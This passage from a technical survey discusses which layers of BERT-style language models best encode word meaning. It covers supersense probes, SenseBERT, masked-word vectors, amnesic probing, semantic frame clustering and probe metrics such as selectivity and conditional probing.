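| 2 | 0.688 | 0.043 | 0.756 |
| 3 | 0.708 | 0.020 | 0.762 |
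| 4 | 0.737 | 0.029 | 0.773 |
| 5 | 0.766 | 0.029 | 0.783 |
| 6 | 0.777 | 0.011 | 0.788 |
| 7 | 0.790 | 0.013 | 0.790 |
| 8 | 0.810 | 0.020 | 0.802 |
| 9 | 0.824 | 0.014 | 0.806 |
| 10 | 0.828 | 0.004 | **0.809** |
| 11 | 0.830 | 0.002 | 0.808 |
| 12 | **0.831** | 0.001 | 0.806 |

The paper puts BERT's performance at "almost 85% F1", but its highest score is 0.836, at layer 11 on the development words.

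The largest single gain comes between layers 1 and 2, and about 70% of the total gain comes by layer 6. The top two layers together add only 0.003. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these layers serve the training task of predicting masked words and do little to interpret the word in context. That is plausible, but the gains would also level off if the data limited how well any layer could do. Some sentences, such as one that says only that an actor had been in "Goodfellas", don't contain enough information to determine a word's supersense.

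Supersense scores never fall in the top layers. Layer 12 of BERT-base is level with the best layer here, whereas in word sense disambiguation it was one and a half to two points below the best. The coarser categories or the much more powerful classifiers could explain the difference.

Much of the score can be reached without BERT. As a baseline, Zhao and colleagues gave every word a random vector and averaged the vectors of all the words in the sentence. This scored 0.630, barely less than BERT's layer 1, because the classifiers can learn that certain words tend to appear near places or people. Averaging static fastText vectors scored 0.707, which BERT first exceeds at layer 3. BERT's best layer scored 0.831, but its 0.124 lead over fastText is a better measure of what the transformer contributes.

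The averages in the last column also do best near the top, at layers 10 and 11. But when Vulić and colleagues averaged BERT's vectors to compare words by cosine similarity, the best layers were 1 to 5. The two results are compatible because a trained classifier can use information that cosine similarity barely reflects, as their relation classifier did at the top layer.

The best average (0.809) also beats the best static embedding in the study (0.787). Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that BERT's strength may lie mainly in how it learns about words, and less in the vectors it produces for each context. The comparison doesn't really support this, because each average is made from vectors that BERT produced in context.

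### How much of the sentence is needed

To find out how far the useful context extends from the target word, Zhao and colleagues cut each sentence to 0, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 words on each side of it. With no context, all layers did about equally badly. The first two to four words on each side brought most of the improvement, and wider windows added little. They concluded that BERT makes good use of about five words on each side, although they didn't test that size.

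In "The Azande speak Zande, which they call Pa-Zande", the word "Zande" could mean the people or their language. The classifiers predicted the wrong class without context, but the right one when given the two words on each side, which include "speak".

The higher layers gained more from wide windows than the lower ones. Choosing a layer based on results from full sentences may therefore matter less for search queries or headlines, which have little context.

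### What fine-tuning changes

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on four tasks and probed the resulting models. Two of the tasks, part-of-speech tagging and named entity recognition, require a label for every word. The other two, judging the sentiment of a film review and deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases, use only the vector of the special marker at the start of the input.

They first reused the classifiers trained on the original BERT. After fine-tuning for part-of-speech tagging, the layer 12 score on the development words fell from 0.835 to 0.072. When they trained new classifiers on the fine-tuned vectors, the score recovered to 0.735. Most of the information was therefore still there, but in a form the old classifiers couldn't decode, so a classifier trained on one version of BERT shouldn't be used on another.

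The remaining loss of 0.1 was the largest of the four models. With new classifiers, the models for named entities and sentiment lost very little, and the paraphrase model improved slightly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that part-of-speech tagging pushes grammatical information into the upper layers, where it displaces some information about meaning, but they didn't test this explanation directly.

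The lower layers changed little in all four models. So someone who has only a fine-tuned BERT and wants general categories of meaning has a reason to avoid the last layer, even though it is a good choice in the original model.

### Prepositions and adverbs

WordNet puts all adverbs in a single supersense, which therefore gives little information about their meaning. *Adverbs Revisited* (2025) proposes a set of adverb supersenses to fill this gap. WordNet doesn't include prepositions, so it has no supersenses for them.

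Prepositions are a good test of context because a word such as "at" reveals little by itself. Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, included them in a broad comparison of layers, with separate labels for role and function. In "She works at a bank", "at" marks a place (its function) and introduces her employer (its role). Zhao and colleagues cite the study for the finding that higher layers are generally better for tasks about meaning, although BERT's top layers can still perform worse than its best layer.

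### Training a model to predict supersenses

Ordinary BERT never sees a supersense label, whereas SenseBERT, the variant that Levine and colleagues trained, learns to predict supersenses along with words.

Nobody had to label the training text by hand. For each masked word, WordNet supplies a list of allowed supersenses, and the model gets credit for predicting any of them. If n is the number of allowed supersenses and p(s) is the probability that the model gives to supersense s, the additional loss is

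−log Σₛ p(s) − (1/n) Σₛ log p(s)

where both sums run over the allowed supersenses only. The first term is low when the allowed supersenses have a high total probability. The second term keeps the model from settling too early on one of them. If two supersenses are allowed and the model gives them 0.6 and 0.2, the loss is 0.22 + 1.06 = 1.28. With 0.4 each, the total probability is the same but the loss is 0.22 + 0.92 = 1.14.

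The model learns the correct supersense from many examples. "This bass is delicious", "This chocolate is delicious" and "This pickle is delicious" are identical once the noun is masked. The three nouns have different lists of allowed supersenses, but noun.food is on all of them, so the model learns to predict noun.food in that context.

Levine and colleagues replaced the fine-grained labels in SemCor and the standard disambiguation benchmark with supersenses. They trained a linear classifier on each model's frozen output vectors, and separately fine-tuned the whole model.

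| Model | Frozen | Fine-tuned | Gain from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 65.1 | 79.2 | 14.1 |
| BERT-large | 67.3 | 81.1 | 13.8 |
| SenseBERT-base | 75.6 | 83.0 | 7.4 |
| SenseBERT-large | 79.5 | 83.7 | 4.2 |

With frozen vectors, SenseBERT leads BERT by 10.5 points in the base size and 12.2 in the large. After fine-tuning, the lead shrinks to 3.8 and 2.6 points. So ordinary BERT can learn to assign supersenses nearly as well, but without fine-tuning, a linear classifier can't easily read them from BERT's last layer.

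BERT-base's upper layers distinguish supersenses better than the frozen score of 65.1 suggests. On the same benchmark, Loureiro and colleagues got 72.2% of the fine-grained senses right with BERT-base and the nearest-centroid method. A correct sense always has the correct supersense, so that method would score at least 72.2% on supersenses too. It had an important advantage, because it chose only among the senses each word can have, whereas the linear classifier had to choose from all 45 categories. It also used the sum of the last four layers.

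Part of SenseBERT's lead may also come from its input. For every visible word, the model adds the vectors of the allowed supersenses to the word's input vector. "Sword" therefore enters layer 1 already marked as an artifact, and the classifier may only have to recover that mark from the model's output. Since the word is visible in the test, the frozen scores can't separate the benefit of this marking from better use of context.

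One of the paper's examples does depend on context. In a sentence where "a battery of" means a set of things, BERT predicted noun.artifact, while SenseBERT correctly predicted noun.group. But Levine and colleagues picked the example because only SenseBERT got it right, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

SenseBERT also has a larger vocabulary, of 60,000 tokens, and more often masks words that have only one supersense. The vocabulary doesn't explain the whole improvement, since a version with BERT's original 30,000 tokens still scored 81.9 after fine-tuning, compared with 79.2 for BERT-base.

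The frozen test used only the last layer, so there are no scores for the other layers. Using layer 9 or 10 of ordinary BERT might well have reduced the gap.

### Clusters instead of labels

In *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022) examined which categories stand out in each layer's vectors without training a probe. They took about 25,000 words from news text, with ten uses of each, and grouped each layer's vectors into 1,000 clusters. They tested seven twelve-layer models, including BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R.

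A cluster counted as a match for a supersense if at least 90% of its words belonged to that supersense. (The paper's printed formula divides by the number of words in the supersense, but its examples divide by the number in the cluster.) A cluster of words for parts of the face, for instance, would match noun.body even though it leaves out other body parts, so a layer can get credit for dividing a supersense into smaller groups.

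Between 11% and 21% of clusters matched a WordNet category, depending on the model. Matches were most common in the lower layers and became rarer towards the top, the opposite of the rise that Zhao and colleagues found. Clusters that matched grammatical categories were most common around layers 8 to 10. The paper shows these trends only as curves, without a score for each layer.

The disagreement about meaning comes largely from the labels. Sajjad and colleagues point out that their WordNet labels ignore context, while their grammatical labels depend on it. Suppose "mouse" is labeled as an animal in every sentence. A lower layer that groups all uses of "mouse" with "rat" and "hamster" matches the label, while a higher layer that moves the computer mouse next to "keyboard" may not, even though it represents the word better. The decline is therefore poor evidence that the upper layers lose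 information about categories.

It does show that broad categories are prominent in the lower layers even without a trained probe, at least for words in their usual meaning. This agrees with the lower layers' high scores for names with one usual class. The trends held with 600 clusters instead of 1,000. ALBERT, which shares weights across layers, varied less from layer to layer than the other models.

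### More abstract classes

In *Do Transformers Encode a Foundational Ontology?*, Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2022) used still broader categories. They took six classes from DOLCE, a system of very general categories meant to reflect how people think and speak. For example, "baby" is classed as a socially constructed person, "car" as a non-agentive functional object and "trusted" as a cognitive event. An automatic tool assigned the classes to words in the Brown corpus according to their WordNet entries, and the researchers checked all 2,760 examples by hand.

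For each target word, they joined the vectors of the last four layers (9 to 12 in BERT-base). On BERT-base, a linear probe was 49% accurate and a small neural network 64%, compared with 17% for guessing. The linear probe was 30 percentage points more accurate than the same kind of probe trained on random labels, a difference called selectivity, so it had picked up real information about the classes.

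Fine-tuned models reached 0.86 to 0.90, but on a different version of the task and with three times as much training data. By the paper's reported split, the probes had only 552 training examples, each with 3,072 input numbers. Their modest scores could reflect the small training set as easily as the quality of the vectors.

Jullien and colleagues didn't compare single layers, so their study can't show whether very abstract classes are easiest to find in different layers from ordinary supersenses. The classes also came from a fixed mapping of words, which makes it hard to tell how much the probes relied on context.

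### Results since 2025

Recent layer-by-layer studies of BERT-style models have mostly covered other aspects of meaning. *Where meaning lives* (2026), for example, examines psycholinguistic features of words in both BERT-style and left-to-right models. The closest results to a supersense test are the SemCor scores from Teglia and colleagues. A probe that picks the correct sense also picks the correct supersense, so the supersense score for DeBERTa-v3 would be at least 71.5 at layer 8 and 55.6 at layer 12, if the probe knows each word's possible senses.

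These minimums can't be used to rank the layers. If most errors at layer 12 are mix-ups between two senses in the same supersense, such as two kinds of motion for "run", the layer's supersense score could be far above 55.6. Merging the sense labels into supersenses and scoring the same vectors again would show how the layers rank in all five models in that study.

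## What changes when the target word is masked

In nearly all the tests so far, the model could see the target word. When a researcher replaces the word with [MASK], the vector at that position can draw only on the rest of the sentence. Such vectors capture what kind of thing the word refers to but are poor at distinguishing similar words. There are reasons to expect the best layer to be higher for masked words than for visible ones, but nobody seems to have tested this directly on word meaning in a BERT-style model.

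### One sentence, two starting points

| | "The boat reached the bank." | "The boat reached the [MASK]." |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 vector | the word "bank" and its position | the mask token and its position |
| Layer 1 query | depends on "bank" | the same whichever word is hidden |
| What context adds | which kind of bank | what a boat might reach |
| Most that the last layer can hold | the word and its sense | whatever the sentence reveals |

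The second row matters because a token's query is computed from its own vector. Training may have shaped the query for "bank" to pick out words such as "boat" and "money", which indicate which sense is meant. At the masked position, the query can't depend on the other words in the sentence until layer 2.

The context also limits how much the masked vector can encode about the target word. In "The boat reached the [MASK]", the missing word could be "shore", "dock" or "island", and no amount of processing can determine which.

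Masking the target word should make a later layer the best choice. When the word is visible, its vector starts with information about the word's form, which fades in later layers as the vector gains information about context. Suppose that at layers 2, 6 and 12, word form adds 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to the score on some task, and context adds 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8. The totals are 1.1, 1.2 and 1.1, so layer 6 is best. Masking removes the contribution of word form and leaves 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, so layer 12 is best.

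Masking the target word should shift the best layer upward most for comparing different words, where word form helps most. The shift should be small for distinguishing senses of one word, because the best layers for that task are already high. Even with masking, the last layer may not be the best, because its output is still used to predict a single vocabulary item.

### Guesses from every layer

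In *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*, Aoyama and Schneider (2022) masked each of the 55,590 tokens in a collection of English web reviews, one at a time. They applied BERT-base's own prediction head to every layer's vector at the masked position and checked whether the top prediction was the original word, or at least had the same part of speech.

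The share of guesses with the right part of speech rose quickly in the lower layers and then levelled off, while the share with the right word climbed steadily through to the last layer. For example, one review said that somebody had fixed the writer's [MASK] doors, where the masked word was "garage". The top guesses were "own", "new" and "prison" at layer 3, "own", "private" and "bedroom" at layer 6, and "car", "garage" and "front" at layer 12.

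Kao and colleagues found that the same procedure can usually recover the word from the intermediate layers already when nothing is masked. Inferring a masked word requires the whole network.

To summarise where the gains occur, Aoyama and Schneider calculated an "expected layer". If Δ(ℓ) is the score at layer ℓ minus the score at the layer below, it is

expected layer = Σ ℓ · Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

Equal gains at all twelve layers would give 6.5. These are some of the results:

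| Hidden token | Right part of speech | Right word |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 3.68 | 5.22 |
| Determiners, such as "the" | 2.16 | 3.11 |
| Verbs | 3.96 | 6.73 |
| Nouns | 3.98 | 7.53 |
| Proper nouns | 6.68 | 8.05 |

Nouns probably come later than determiners because there are many more nouns to choose from. In idioms and other fixed expressions, where fewer words fit, the figure for nouns drops from 7.53 to 6.99.

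The expected layer is the average layer number weighted by the gain in score at each layer, so it may differ from the best layer. If the score rises only at layer 2, by 0.2, and at layer 8, by 0.1, the expected layer is (2 × 0.2 + 8 × 0.1) / 0.3 = 4, although layer 8 performs better than layer 4. For masked nouns, the expected layer is 7.53, but the best guesses come from the top of the network.

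Part of that advantage may come from the method. Aoyama and Schneider point out that BERT's training fits the head to the last layer only. A middle layer could hold the right answer in a form that the head can't use.

### Readable late, needed early

A probe can find information in a layer even if the model never uses that information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore removed information from BERT-base's vectors and measured how much worse its word predictions became, both with the target word visible and with it masked.

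To remove part of speech, they trained a linear classifier to predict it and then projected the vectors so that the classifier's output became zero. If W holds the classifier's weights and h is a vector, the projection P satisfies

W P h = 0

They repeated this with new classifiers until none did noticeably better than always guessing the most common category. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. These are the percentages for a coarse set of twelve parts of speech at the last layer:

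| | Target visible | Target masked |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's accuracy on part of speech | 92.3 | 84.4 |
| BERT's accuracy in predicting the word | 94.1 | 57.0 |
| The same, without part of speech | 61.9 | 33.3 |
| The same, without random directions | 89.7 | 54.6 |

The context reveals a hidden word's part of speech far more often than it reveals the word itself. BERT also relies on part-of-speech information, since removing it does much more harm than removing random directions.

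They then removed part-of-speech information from one layer at a time and let the rest of the network run as usual. With the target visible, accuracy fell most at layer 11, by 41 percentage points. With the target masked, it fell most around layer 3 and again at layer 12. For named entity categories, such as person and place, masking the target also moved the largest drop earlier, from layer 11 to layer 4.

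The experiment shows where the model needs the information, which can differ from where a researcher can best read it, so the result does not necessarily contradict the prediction that masking moves the useful layers up. With the target masked, a probe could read part of speech accurately only towards the last layers, whereas with the target visible it was over 80% accurate at every layer. This shift is in the predicted direction, but it is for a grammatical property rather than word meaning.

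The early dependence in the masked case makes sense if BERT first determines what kind of word is missing and then narrows down the candidates. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information at layer 2 with the target masked, probes on later layers reached only 33% to 42% accuracy, compared with 32% from always guessing the most common category. With the target visible, later layers restored most of the information removed from any of the first seven layers. Removal from higher layers had a more lasting effect, perhaps because fewer layers remained to restore the information.

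Elazar and colleagues warn against comparing the size of the damage between the two settings, because they removed different numbers of directions in each. The change in which layer matters most is safer to rely on. They did not test word senses or supersenses.

### Before and after the model receives the word

The most direct test of the prediction about word meaning comes from a 24-layer GPT-2 model. *Representation and Pre-Activation of Lexical-Semantic Knowledge in Neural Language Models* (Derby, Miller and Devereux, 2021) compares the vector at the target word with the vector just before it. As in Llama 2, the model uses the earlier vector to predict the target, so that vector is roughly comparable to a masked one.

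They took up to 500 sentences per word and averaged the vectors at each position. They then compared the cosine similarities between words with human ratings. In a separate test, they used linear probes to predict properties that people had listed for 638 concepts, such as being green or used for cutting. The table gives the best layer in each case, with the correlation or F1 score in brackets.

| Test | Before the word | At the word |
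|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353, similarity part | 23 (0.439) | 8 (0.749) |
| WordSim-353, relatedness part | 23 (0.251) | 2 (0.544) |
| MEN | 23 (0.409) | 6 (0.730) |
| SimLex-999 | 3 (0.124) | 3 (0.561) |
| Listed properties | 23 (38.4) | 21 (45.7) |

When the target word is masked, the best layer moves from the lower third of the network to the second-to-last layer on three of the four sets of word pairs. SimLex-999 is the exception, but its correlation is so low (0.124) that the position of its peak means little. For the listed properties, the best layer hardly changes. Trained classifiers also did well on upper layers in earlier tests.

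The vector before the target is an imperfect counterpart to BERT's masked vector. It starts from a real word, often one like "the", and includes nothing from the right-hand side of the sentence, whereas the masked vector starts from a neutral token and draws on both sides. Derby and colleagues left BERT out because it doesn't process words in order.

There is little evidence of a shift in BERT-style models. It consists of word guesses that favour the last layer by design, a result on part of speech, and an analogy with GPT-2. The missing experiment would score masked and visible vectors of the same words at every layer on the same test of meaning. The studies that tested masked vectors on meaning either used only the last layer or didn't report which layer they used.

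### Averaging masked nouns

A single masked vector is a noisy measure of meaning. Schuster and Hegelich (2022), in *From BERT's Point of View*, studied what makes masked vectors differ in BERT-base and DeBERTa-base. They clustered the vectors and found the main directions in which the vectors varied. Then they tried to predict both from simpler information: the other words in the sentence, the sequence of parts of speech, or just the position of the mask.

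The sequence of parts of speech usually worked best, though position alone often did at least half as well. In one dataset, where every hidden word referred to a person, a clearly separate group of BERT's vectors came only from words followed by an apostrophe. In a collection of tweets, BERT's last layer separated words at the end of a sentence from the rest. Two masked vectors can therefore be similar for reasons that have little to do with meaning.

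Averaging over many sentences should cancel much of this. In *Modelling General Properties of Nouns by Selectively Averaging Contextualised Embeddings*, Li, Bouraoui and colleagues (2020) collected up to 500 Wikipedia sentences for each noun, masked the noun and averaged the last-layer vectors from BERT-large. One sentence about bananas describes banoffee pie as a dessert made from [MASK], cream and toffee. BERT's top guesses include "cheese", "sugar", "butter" and "apples", so the sentence shows that the missing word names an ingredient. SenseBERT's training uses the same effect.

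For each category, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to rank nouns by how likely they were to belong to it. The score below is mean average precision, which is 100 if every member ranks above every non-member. For comparison, they also tested visible nouns at the last layer and at the layer that did best on separate tuning data.

| Task | Visible, last layer | Visible, chosen layer | Masked, last layer |
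|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet supersenses | 45.6 | 46.7 | 66.5 |
| Topics, such as music or medicine | 38.7 | 43.4 | 57.4 |
| Everyday categories, such as fruit | 73.0 | 78.5 | 77.5 |
| Commonsense properties (McRae) | 70.8 | 70.4 | 72.5 |
| Commonsense properties (CSLB) | 60.8 | 62.7 | 59.3 |

For supersenses, masking mattered far more than the choice of layer. With visible nouns, single-layer scores ranged from 33.7 at layer 1 to 47.1 at layer 9, so even the best layer was almost 20 points below the masked vectors. (These layer-by-layer results put layer 24 at 42.5, not 45.6, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) In RoBERTa-large, where the last layer was already the best for visible nouns, masking raised the supersense score from 53.0 to 62.3.

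The training data may explain part of the gain from masking. For most tasks, the wrong examples in training were nouns from BERT's vocabulary, so each was a single token. Many of the 18,200 nouns in the supersense test are rare enough that BERT probably splits them into pieces. A classifier that sees the nouns could learn to tell split words from whole ones, which wouldn't help in the test, where the wrong examples came from the other categories. Masking hides this difference by replacing each noun with a single [MASK]. On the McRae properties, which came with real wrong examples, masking added only 1.7 points.

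The effect also appears in the nearest neighbours of individual words, which don't depend on a classifier. When "Austrian" was visible, its neighbours included "Austria", "Vienna" and "archduke". When it was masked, they were "Slovak", "Czech", "Dutch" and other words for nationalities. Masking evidently places a word near others of the same kind, while a visible word is also near its associates and words that look like it.

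This makes masked vectors a worse measure of similarity. On the nouns in SimLex-999, the last layer's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.587 to 0.410 when the nouns were masked. On the similarity part of WordSim-353, it fell from 0.709 to 0.609, while averaging all 24 layers with the nouns visible gave 0.826. Pairs such as "winter" and "summer" or "floor" and "ceiling" fit the same sentences, so their masked vectors are close, but people don't rate them as similar.

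Some sentences contain little information about what a noun has in common with others. One example for "lamb" mentions a recording of "Mary Had a Little Lamb", which makes the missing word obvious but gives no information about the animal. Li and colleagues dropped a sentence's vector if all its nearest neighbours came from sentences with the same noun. This raised the supersense score from 66.5 to 67.8 and the CSLB score from 59.3 to 64.4, above any result for visible nouns.

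The same filter made the results much worse when the nouns were visible. On the McRae nouns, it removed 83.1% of the vectors for visible nouns, compared with 39.7% of those for masked nouns. So even in BERT-large's last layer, the nearest neighbours of a visible noun are mostly other uses of that noun.

### Grouping verbs by meaning

That is a problem for anyone who wants to group different words with the same meaning. *Semantic Frame Induction using Masked Word Embeddings and Two-Step Clustering* (Yamada, Sasano and Takeda, 2021) studies this problem in verbs. It uses FrameNet, a database that assigns words to frames, or types of situation. "Get" belongs to one frame in "get there", another in "get worse" and a third, shared with "acquire", in "get more money". The task is to sort sentences by frame without labels.

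When Yamada and colleagues plotted BERT-base's vectors for the two verbs, the uses of "get" that meant "acquire" lay towards the "acquire" side, but the verbs remained further apart than the frames. With both verbs masked, uses in the same frame came together. They therefore combined the visible and masked vectors in a weighted average:

v = (1 − α) · v_word + α · v_mask

An α of 0 uses only the visible word, and an α of 1 uses only the mask.

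The simple model from the discussion of open sense matching shows how much masking can change the way verbs group. Suppose word form accounts for 60% of a visible verb's squared length and meaning for 40%. Two uses of "get" in different frames then have a cosine similarity of 0.6, while "get" and "acquire" in the same frame have only 0.4, so the verbs group by form. If the masked vector contained only meaning, an α of 0.7 would cut the share of word form to about 6%. The similarities would become 0.06 and 0.94, and the verbs would group by frame. Real masked vectors isolate meaning much less well, which is a reason to keep some of the visible word.

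Yamada and colleagues first clustered the uses of each verb separately, using only masked vectors. They then averaged the combined vectors within each cluster and merged similar clusters across verbs. They tuned α on 255 verbs and tested on 1,017 others, with 47,499 sentences and 393 frames. The score, B-cubed F, reflects how many of the sentences grouped with a given sentence share its frame, and how many of the sentences with that frame are in its group.

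| Method | Tuned α | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One group per verb | none | 48.7 |
| All sentences at once, best method | 0.0 | 45.6 |
| One group per verb, then merge across verbs | 0.9 | 61.4 |
| Cluster each verb's uses, then merge across verbs | 0.7 | 64.4 |

The best α was between 0.6 and 0.9 for all the paper's two-step methods. For clustering all the sentences at once, it was 0, so masking didn't help. Noise could explain this, since a single sentence may give little information about the hidden verb. The paper gives no two-step score for α = 0, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from masking and how much from clustering in two steps.

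Using only masked vectors in the first step is also questionable. Masking a verb such as "get" prevents it from affecting what BERT takes from the context, which it can otherwise do from layer 1 onwards. This could matter even when all the sentences contain the same verb, although Yamada and colleagues reasoned that masking makes no difference in that case.

They also used the tuning verbs to choose the layer but didn't report which it was. For comparison, *Verb Sense Clustering using Contextualized Word Representations for Semantic Frame Induction* (2021) reports the best layers for visible verbs on the easier task of separating the frames of one verb. On FrameNet, the best layer was 9 in BERT-base, 10 in RoBERTa-base and 21 of 24 in BERT-large. On PropBank, which has a different set of frames, the best layers were 7, 6 and 15, in the same order. Testing masked verbs layer by layer on the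 same data would be a good way to check the predicted shift.

### Word form and context in ModernBERT

Masking the target word shows what information remains without it. In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) also did the reverse by removing the context. They measured how well vectors from ModernBERT-large, a newer masked model with 28 layers, reveal the relation between two nouns.

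The nouns came from SemCor and the relations from WordNet, which gave about 2.2 million pairs of word uses in six relations. Cao and colleagues added 500,000 unrelated pairs. The two nouns always came from different sentences, and no noun appeared in both the training and the test data. If e_w and e_v are the vectors of the two nouns, the probe scores each relation r with its own matrix W_r:

z_r = e_wᵀ W_r e_v

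A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because W_r can treat the two nouns differently, the probe can distinguish "a gym is a building" from "a building is a gym", which cosine similarity can't.

They masked the noun to remove word form. To remove context, they changed the attention weights so that each token attended either only to itself or equally to every token. They trained new probes each time. Each score below is the probe's F1 minus the F1 of a probe trained on random vectors.

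| Relation of the second noun to the first | Score | Loss without word form | Loss without context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy (broader kind) | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Hyponymy (narrower kind) | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Holonymy (whole) | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Meronymy (part) | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Synonymy | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Antonymy | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

Losing the context hurts more than losing the word for every relation, and the difference is largest for wholes and parts. (One sentence in the paper's results section states the reverse, but the table, abstract and conclusion all support the finding above.) Word form mattered more in Llama 3.1, a left-to-right model, whose loss for hypernymy was 0.17 without word form and 0.06 without context.

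The losses are averages, which makes them harder to interpret. The loss without word form averages the effect of masking under normal attention and under each of the two altered kinds. When a masked token attends only to itself, it contains nothing about the noun, so the loss measures everything that word form can contribute alone. The 0.11 loss for hypernymy therefore doesn't estimate the drop from masking a noun in an ordinary sentence. The scores are also low, which limits how far removing either kind of information could lower them.

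All these figures are for the last layer. An appendix gives scores for four groups of layers, but only in a graph, and each group averages seven of ModernBERT's layers, which is too coarse to identify the best layer.

Context becomes less useful when the two nouns are further apart in WordNet's hierarchy. Sentences about school gyms and sentences about buildings both tend to mention physical spaces, so context alone suggests a link between the two nouns. A gym is also an object, but sentences about objects in general have little in common with sentences about gyms. For such indirect cases of hypernymy, ModernBERT's loss was 0.10 without word form and 0.06 without context. In the direct cases, the loss was larger without context.

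## How the measuring method changes which layer looks best

BERT-base best matched the human ratings of word pairs in SimLex-999 at layer 3 when Bommasani and colleagues gave each word one average vector, but at layer 9 when Chronis and Erk gave each word several cluster centroids. The best layer therefore depends on the model, the task and the measuring method. Some disagreements between methods reveal something about the vectors, while others come from flaws that affect some layers more than others.

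### Fifty-eight properties of words

Taisiia Tikhomirova and Dirk Wulff deliberately varied the method in *Where meaning lives*. They used 9,966 English words and 58 properties of those words, such as how pleasant a word is, how old people are when they learn it and how quickly they recognise it. Most of the values come from ratings or experiments, but the ten measures of frequency and six of "semantic diversity" (mostly counts of the documents a word appears in) come from text collections.

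They tested every layer of ten models. BERT-large, RoBERTa-large, DeBERTa-v3-large and the text embedding models BGE-M3 and Jina-v3 are BERT-style. The other five read from left to right and have between 14 and 32 billion parameters. Each word got a vector in three ways:

- from the word alone
- from the word in the template "What is the meaning of the word ...?"
- from the average over 50 sentences of web text

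To predict a property from these vectors, they used ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights. If x is a word's vector and y its value on the property, training looks for the weights w that minimise

Σ (y − w · x)² + α‖w‖²

where a larger α means a stronger penalty. The score is R² on words held out of training. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the mean, and negative for anything worse. They drew 4,000 words at random, split them into five parts for training and testing in turn, and repeated this ten times. Then they did the same with the property's values shuffled among the words, and defined selectivity as the difference:

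R²(selectivity) = R²(real values) − R²(shuffled values)

Giving the model context raised median selectivity by 0.112 and helped with all 58 properties. Selectivity peaked more sharply and in later layers when the model saw words alone, whereas in context it stayed at 80% to 90% of its peak through much of the model's depth. The choice of context made about as much difference as the choice of model.

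By selectivity, the last layer was never the best for any property in any model. How the layers just below it rank depends on the score:

| Last fifth of the layers | By selectivity | By raw R² |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-style models, share of all best layers | 7.41% | 29.66% |
| BERT-style models, average drop from the best layer | 0.054 | 0.027 |
| Left-to-right models, share of all best layers | 0.86% | 0.52% |
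| Left-to-right models, average drop from the best layer | 0.070 | 0.051 |

If the best layers were spread evenly, the last fifth of the model would contain 20% of them. So the top layers of a BERT-style model are a poor place to look by one score but a better than average place by the other, even though both scores use the same vectors and regressions.

One possible reason is that selectivity is the R² on the real values minus the R² on shuffled values. With shuffled values there is nothing to learn, and R² ranged from −0.58 to −0.01, so subtracting it raises the score. Suppose layer 12 has an R² of 0.50 on the real values and −0.20 on the shuffled ones, while layer 22 has 0.52 and −0.05. Layer 22 predicts the property better, but layer 12 has the higher selectivity, 0.70 against 0.57, because the regression overfits more on layer 12.

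Tikhomirova and Wulff also wanted selectivity to guard against probes that exploit related properties, such as frequency when the target is familiarity. Shuffling can't do that, because it also destroys the link with frequency. Raw R² on new words seems the safer guide to which layer predicts a property best.

The order in which properties become readable is a sturdier result than any single peak. For each property they calculated a centre of mass,

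centre of mass = Σ (ℓ/L) · Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

where L is the number of layers and Δ(ℓ) is the selectivity at layer ℓ minus the lowest selectivity at any layer. Frequency and other facts about a word's use came early, while pleasantness, concreteness and social meaning came later. With averaged sentences, the order correlated above 0.30 between every two models, and above 0.70 between some of the same type. It held up without the frequency and diversity measures. Like the expected layer for masked words, however, the centre of mass needn't coincide with the best layer.

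### Control tasks and memorising

John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced selectivity in 2019 for a different purpose, to detect probes that memorise. In their control tasks, every word form gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, and the same word forms appear in training and testing. A probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its label. If it scores 0.95 on the real task and 0.90 on the control task, its selectivity is the difference, 0.05, and much of the 0.95 could come from memorisation.

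A high control score is a warning in that design. In *Where meaning lives*, the test words are new, so the probe can't use remembered labels, and the control score shows how badly it overfits. Both measures are called selectivity and calculated by subtraction, but they shouldn't be compared.

The type of probe also matters. When Li and Subramani replaced their linear probe with a small neural network of 64 hidden units, it identified words' dictionary forms more accurately, and its accuracy fell less with depth. BERT was among the models that gained most. Some of the apparent loss of word identity in BERT's upper layers is therefore a change in how that information is encoded, which a linear probe can't decode. For grammatical endings, such as those that mark tense and number, the two probes gave nearly the same results at all depths.

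### Giving the probe layer 0 as well

In the earlier supersense example, a probe that memorised each word's usual category got 950 uses right. A probe on a higher layer got 940 right, although it was correct on 180 of the 200 ambiguous uses. A probe with access to both the usual categories and the higher layer could get the 800 unambiguous uses and 180 of the ambiguous ones right, for a total of 980.

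Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, built a method on this idea. They train one probe on the layer 0 vector joined end to end with the vector from layer ℓ, and another on the layer 0 vector joined with zeros. The layer's score is the difference:

conditional score = score[layer 0 and layer ℓ] − score[layer 0 and zeros]

In the example, this gives 980 − 950 = 30 uses, while the ordinary comparison gives 940 − 950 = −10. A layer's score no longer drops because the layer lacks information that layer 0 already provides.

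The results are in bits. If the layer 0 probe gives each correct label a probability p of 0.5, its average −log₂ p is 1. If adding layer ℓ raises the probability to 0.8, the average falls to 0.32, so layer ℓ contributes 0.68 bits.

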